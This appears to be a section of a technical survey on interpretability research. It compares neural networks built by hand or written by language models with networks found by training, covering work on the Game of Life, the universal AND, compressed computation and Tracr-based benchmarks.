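*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and combine success at the task with penalties for side effects, large edits and heavy computation. On the six writing tasks, which include writing networks that play games and moving a logic circuit into a larger language model, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.86, Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. The best score for repairing networks was 0.57, from a model that skipped four of the 13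 repair tasks.

These results support Lehmann's finding that only the strongest models write working networks reliably. They provide no evidence about fragility, because none of the tasks adds noise to the weights. Goworek and colleagues list four main findings, none of which concerns noise.

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* comes closer, with a test that removes one written fact at a time. Three language models wrote networks to answer school science questions. When free to choose the design, all three stored their facts as rows of a table, with a fixed procedure for looking them up. Removing one line of the written text changed at most two of the 3,530 test answers on average. In two transformers that Opus 5.5 wrote for the same questions, removing a line changed an average of 5 answers in one and 1,351 in the other. The second transformer's build script drew all its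 word codes from one sequence of random numbers, so removing a line changed almost every code after it.

The transformers also suffered from interference. For a related task, Opus 5.5 stored about 2,800 answer words in 58 dimensions. On its own practice questions, it measured a score of 0.37 out of 1 without interference between the words and about 0.25 inside the transformer. This test measures the effect of deleting a fact completely, so it does not show how small errors in all their weights would affect the tables.

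### How much of the fragility comes from the design

Lehmann's results do not mean that constructed circuits are fragile in general. Norton's computer, for example, tolerates errors of up to 1/16 in its nonzero weights, which are all 1 or −1. Astra's original and robust networks have the same layout and number of weights, yet their tolerance differs by a factor of about 10,000.

The fixed design has room for restoring gates, even in its repeated layer. Take a flood fill in which p is 1 if a cell is open, and s counts the marked cells among that cell and its four neighbours. The cell should become marked if p is 1 and s is at least 1. The restoring function R computes this as

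R(s + 5p − 5)

because the sum is at least 1 in exactly those cases and otherwise at most 0. If the weights inside R are exact, it removes any error of up to 1/4 in the sum on every pass. R needs two ReLU neurons per cell, and the repeated layer has 16. An additional input has to mark the starting cell.

Feedback from exact arithmetic alone gives a language model no reason to add neurons that protect against noise. The low tolerance in Lehmann's noise tests is therefore that of networks written without any requirement for robustness. The tests also do not show that written weights are more fragile than trained ones, because they did not include trained networks of the same design.

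## Whether trained networks contain circuits like the constructed ones

A construction proves that some weights compute a function, but training may fail to find such weights, or may find ones that compute it in a different way. For example, ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) both compute XOR with two neurons, but the neurons respond to different inputs. Someone who knew only the first formula could easily misread a network that had learned the second.

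### Small networks that training rarely finds

The Game of Life is a good test of whether training finds weights that are known to exist. In each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell is dead. Let N be the number of live neighbours and c the cell's own state. The cell should be alive in the next step exactly when 2N + c is 5, 6 or 7. Three ReLU neurons can check this:

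y = ReLU(2 − ReLU(2N + c − 6) − ReLU(6 − 2N − c))

| 2N + c | 4 or less | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A final sigmoid neuron converts any positive y to nearly 1 and a y of 0 to nearly 0. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every cell, so it needs only 25 weights and biases in total.

In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), Springer and Kenyon set the weights of a network with this layout by hand, then tried to train the same layout. After a million examples, only 3 of 64 random starting points had led to a perfect network. Networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time. To predict two steps ahead, they stacked two copies of the layout, and none of these minimal networks learned the task. For three or more steps, even networks 24 times as wide as necessary succeeded less than half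 the time. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports failing to train a minimal network for three or more steps.

Starting close to a solution did not help much. Springer and Kenyon took a network that had already learned the rule, flipped the sign of one weight, and trained it again. It succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 5% from random starting points.

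The choice of nonlinearity matters a great deal, however. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, trained the minimal one-step layout 16 times with each of several functions:

| Function in place of ReLU | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (ReLU) | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero | 4 of 16 |
| SiLU | 15 of 16 |
| Square | 15 of 16 |

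The result for ReLU is consistent with the earlier one, because a method that works 5% of the time fails 16 times in a row almost half the time. Squaring suits the rule because (2N + c − 6)² is at most 1 when the cell should be alive and at least 4 otherwise. A quadratic function with trainable coefficients succeeded in all 128 runs, even when the weights after the first layer stayed at their random starting values. The minimal network is therefore hard to train with ReLU, but neither the rule nor the small size makes it hard to train in general. Flat stretches in the nonlinearity may partly explain the difficulty with ReLU, as they did when Lehmann trained the designs written by language models.

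Training can also fail because the examples don't determine the algorithm. Suppose a network should learn parity, but every training string contains at most one 1. Parity and OR then give the same answer on every example. On these strings, ALTA's parity program never applies the rule that turns a running parity of 1 back into 0. The compiled network contains this rule anyway, but a trained network can fit the examples without learning it.

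Shaw and colleagues studied this problem using compiled programs. They recorded the program's intermediate values on each training example and trained a transformer to reproduce them, so it had to learn the individual steps as well as the final answer. They also checked which parts of the program the examples covered, to identify training sets that did not determine the correct behaviour on the test set. The trained transformers' results agreed with these predictions.

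### What training finds for the universal AND

Even a network that learns the right function may not use the constructed mechanism. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested this with the universal AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of inputs readable from a layer of shared neurons. The standard network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, exactly three of which were active (equal to 1) at a time. A second trained layer produced an output for each of the 4,950 pairs. Most pairs have no active input, so Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally.

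In Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction, each neuron has weight 1 on a small random subset of the inputs and weight 0 on the rest. Each trained neuron instead used every input, with only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others. There was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

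| Active | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 | Read-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The read-off adds the average outputs of the two groups whose weights are equal, subtracts those of the other two groups, and multiplies the result by 4. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of these groups, so every neuron contributes to every output. This remained true even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

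Hänni and colleagues' read-off for random weights works the same way. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the read-offs, the trained read-offs followed a similar pattern. Also training the first layer reduced the loss only by a constant factor. The result is therefore better evidence for the random-weight construction than for the sparse one, and most of the learned structure is in the read-offs.

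Newgas also estimated how much the other active inputs disturb each read-off. With d neurons, m inputs and s of them active, the variance of the error is, apart from constant factors:

| Circuit | Variance of the read-off |
|---|---|
| Dense, as trained | s²/d |
| Sparse, as constructed | s/(√d log²m) |

In a dense circuit, each neuron picks up more noise, but each read-off can average over all d neurons instead of a small fraction. By these estimates, the dense circuit is more accurate if s grows more slowly than √d/log²m, and the sparse one if s grows faster.

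This comparison doesn't explain the trained network, because the formulas don't hold at its size. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, √d/log²m is about 0.7 (using base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1), which is below the three active inputs in the experiment. The sparse construction would also need each neuron to read a fraction log²m/√d of the inputs, which is about 1.4, more than all of them. Newgas's other explanation is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that was used throughout training. This penalty favours spreading a calculation over many neurons, because ten weights of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of one weight of 1.

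The variance also leaves out the systematic error that other active inputs cause in the sparse construction. Including it would further favour the dense circuit. However, the experiment always had exactly s active inputs, so training could tune the read-offs to that number, whereas the sparse construction has to work for any number up to s.

The dense circuit appeared only when few inputs were active. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training often produced a read-off of roughly 0.4(x + y), which is a weighted sum of the inputs rather than their AND. This happened especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. In other cases, training changed only the read-offs and left the first layer at its initial weights.

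### The dispute over compressed computation

Another task tests whether a network can share neurons without a separate read-off for every pair. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them 0, and has to output the ReLU of each one using only 50 ReLU neurons. The simplest approach gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that had a lower loss than this approach, and they took the lower loss as evidence that the 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

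Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection around the neurons. Braun and colleagues had stored the inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Random directions overlap slightly, so reading back one input also picked up small amounts of the others. The network could reduce its loss by cancelling these unwanted amounts, without computing any additional ReLUs.

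When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage when they trained it further without mixing. They did not work out the complete mechanism, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. But the experiments still show that a low loss on the original task is not evidence of shared computation.

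Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection. The network still learned only half the functions when trained with the usual mean squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when they used the fourth power of the error instead.

A small calculation shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a network can either compute one function exactly and have an error of 1 on another, or have an error of 0.8 on both:

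| Errors | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.82 |

Squared error favours the first option, while the fourth power favours sharing. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

The solution they found resembles the sparse construction much more than Newgas's does. Each input has a code of five to seven neurons, which it connects to with weights of about 0.34, while its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity from one input's code to another input's code of the same length, the strongest output always changed to the second input's.

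They also rebuilt the network by hand with random codes, which they adjusted to reduce the overlap between inputs. Three numbers set the weights: one for connections within a code, one for all other connections, and one for the scale of the output. The best version had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network, whereas computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gave a loss about 28 times as high. A simple construction therefore explains most, but not all, of the trained solution.

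The task is easier than computing gates such as AND, though, because each output depends on only one input rather than a combination of two. Shi and colleagues report that the network's outputs are systematically too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. This limits how much active inputs interfere with the outputs of inactive ones. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers in this dispute, so the revised conclusion still needs an independent test.

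All these networks have a single layer of neurons, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would develop anything like Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites separate work in which the same two researchers report evidence from perturbation experiments of error correction for individual features in large language models. This correction would serve a similar function to a restoring layer, but it might use a different mechanism.

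### Reading formulas from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for shared neurons in networks that had learned whole Boolean formulas. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Its formula grouped the inputs into eight pairs, and the network had to output 1 whenever both inputs in at least one pair were 1.

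The trained weights looked disordered until the researchers placed paired inputs side by side and grouped the neurons by the sign of their output weights. In neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights, and the bias was negative, as in an AND gate. The neurons with positive weights on both inputs form the pair's code. For example, the code for inputs 3 and 11 had six neurons, the code for inputs 9 and 13 had four, and the two codes shared two neurons. These codes play the same role as the output channels in Adler and Shavit's earlier construction, where each AND has its own random set of neurons.

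The neurons with negative output weights have no counterpart in that construction. They tend to have weights of opposite sign on the two inputs of a pair, so they respond when only one of the two is 1. They then lower the final output, which helps cancel false signals from overlapping codes. The trained weights also varied in size instead of being 0 or 1. Across ten such networks, the neurons with positive output weights had an average bias of −0.61, compared with −1 in the construction.

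Adler, Alistarh and Shavit tested whether the codes were a coincidence by counting them in networks that computed ANDs of four inputs. In networks with 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had an average of about 14 neurons with positive weights on all four inputs and a positive output weight, compared with about two expected if the signs were random.

The codes explain why these networks started to make errors when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. With 32 inputs and 32 neurons, about 16 neurons have positive output weights, and each of those has positive weights on about 16 inputs. Each of these neurons has room for four non-overlapping ANDs, which makes 64 places in total. With 32 ANDs, each AND gets about two neurons, and the researchers found that errors began when the average number of neurons per AND fell below about 1.5 to 2.

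The experiments therefore confirm that training can produce codes that share neurons. But these networks did not accurately compute more four-input ANDs than they had neurons, which the theoretical constructions can do. Formulas made of two-input ANDs could contain many more ANDs, because their codes can overlap more. The network with eight pairs used overlapping codes even though it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. The researchers suspect that gradient descent finds overlapping solutions because there are more of them.

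A trained network may also use a different circuit from the one the formula suggests. When researchers trained networks on an AND of eight ORs, most first-layer neurons detected pairs in which both inputs were 0, rather than computing the ORs as the researchers had expected. Any such pair lowered the output. The two circuits are logically equivalent, but someone looking for OR gates in the first layer would not find them.

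Another experiment tested whether the codes could predict what a network had detected. The network had 128 inputs and had to decide whether they contained a run of four consecutive 1s. The researchers read a code for each possible position of a run and compared it with the neurons' activity. This gave the right yes-or-no answer more than 92% of the time, compared with about 99% for the full network. It identified the exact positions of all the runs 83% of the time, although the network was never trained to report them. The method used the signs of the weights to find the codes, but it also needed the sizes of the weights and a manually chosen threshold.

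Codes are harder to read this way when a fixed matrix mixes the inputs before the first layer. The weights then look random, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix reveals the codes again. For deeper networks, the researchers propose decoding one layer at a time, but they do not yet have a general method for recovering the features after a nonlinearity.

### Constructed networks as tests with known answers

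Constructed networks allow a stricter test of interpretability methods than these trained ones because researchers know the mechanism in advance. Lindner and colleagues note that earlier tests with known answers used image classifiers in which researchers could control only part of the mechanism. Tracr instead fixes the mechanism of an entire transformer.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used two Tracr networks to test ACDC, an algorithm that removes the connections in a network that don't matter for the output. One network computed the fraction of earlier tokens that were "x", and the other reversed a list. ACDC found exactly the right circuits, with 10 and 15 connections respectively, when it replaced each removed signal with 0.

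This check is useful but easy, because most activations in a Tracr network are already 0, so replacing an unused signal with 0 usually changes nothing. In an ordinary trained network, a signal may have a nonzero average that later layers depend on, so setting it to 0 can disrupt the output even if the signal carries no information about the task.

Compiled networks are also poorly suited to testing methods that compare different kinds of input. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that looks for attention heads that are active on examples of a task and inactive on other inputs. Its tests included four Tracr programs, but a Tracr network runs its one program on every input, so its circuit is never inactive. The tests therefore had to simulate the method.

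TracrBench, a 2024 benchmark, provides a larger collection of compiled programs. A method is less likely to succeed by luck when tested on more programs, but the individual networks are still no more like trained ones.

### Whether compiled networks are too clean

*InterpBench* (2024) objects that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are 0, none of its features are in superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the network's activity. An interpretability method could score well by exploiting these properties and then fail on a language model.

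Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this question by compressing compiled networks, which forced some of their variables to overlap. The original program still described the compressed "x" network well, but it was a poorer description of the compressed sorting network, whose layers no longer matched the original's. Compression therefore made the networks somewhat more realistic, but it also made their correct description less certain. It left the compiled weights unchanged, so the results were still far from networks that had learned the task.

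*InterpBench* instead trains all the weights of an ordinary transformer to implement a known circuit. The method repeatedly copies one component's activity from a run on a second input into a run on the first. It then adjusts the weights so that this swap changes the output as the same swap would in the known program. In the "x" program, for instance, replacing the `is_x` values with those from another input should give the fraction for that input. *InterpBench* uses a stricter version of the method that also trains the components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. According to *InterpBench*, the resulting weights and activations are similar to those of naturally trained transformers.

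This answers the objection better because the known circuit is now implemented in realistic weights. But Tracr guarantees its circuit by construction, whereas the evidence for this one comes from training and testing on swaps. A small training error could leave part of the calculation outside the intended components, and a method that correctly found this part would lose points.

Realistic weights also do not guarantee a realistic mechanism. Someone still has to write the program and assign each step to a component, and training then enforces that assignment. Newgas's network had no such assignment, and every neuron contributed to every output. A method that searches for a few important components could do well on Tracr and *InterpBench* networks but fail on a circuit like Newgas's.

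Ordinary training can also start from compiled weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) did this with ALTA's parity program. The compiler's weights were incompatible with layer normalisation, so the experiments used a tanh-based normalisation and changed how the compiler encodes categorical variables. According to the paper, this encoding also makes the weights more robust to noise. Such a network starts with a known mechanism, but anyone who uses it as a test after training has to check whether the mechanism is still there.

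Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their trained network to test methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms. This network avoids the objection that the circuit is artificial, since training found the codes without a target circuit. However, they have only partly worked out the mechanisms that a method should find. Their three-number description of the trained codes has a loss 13% higher than the network's, and they cannot fully explain the variations in the weights that account for the difference.
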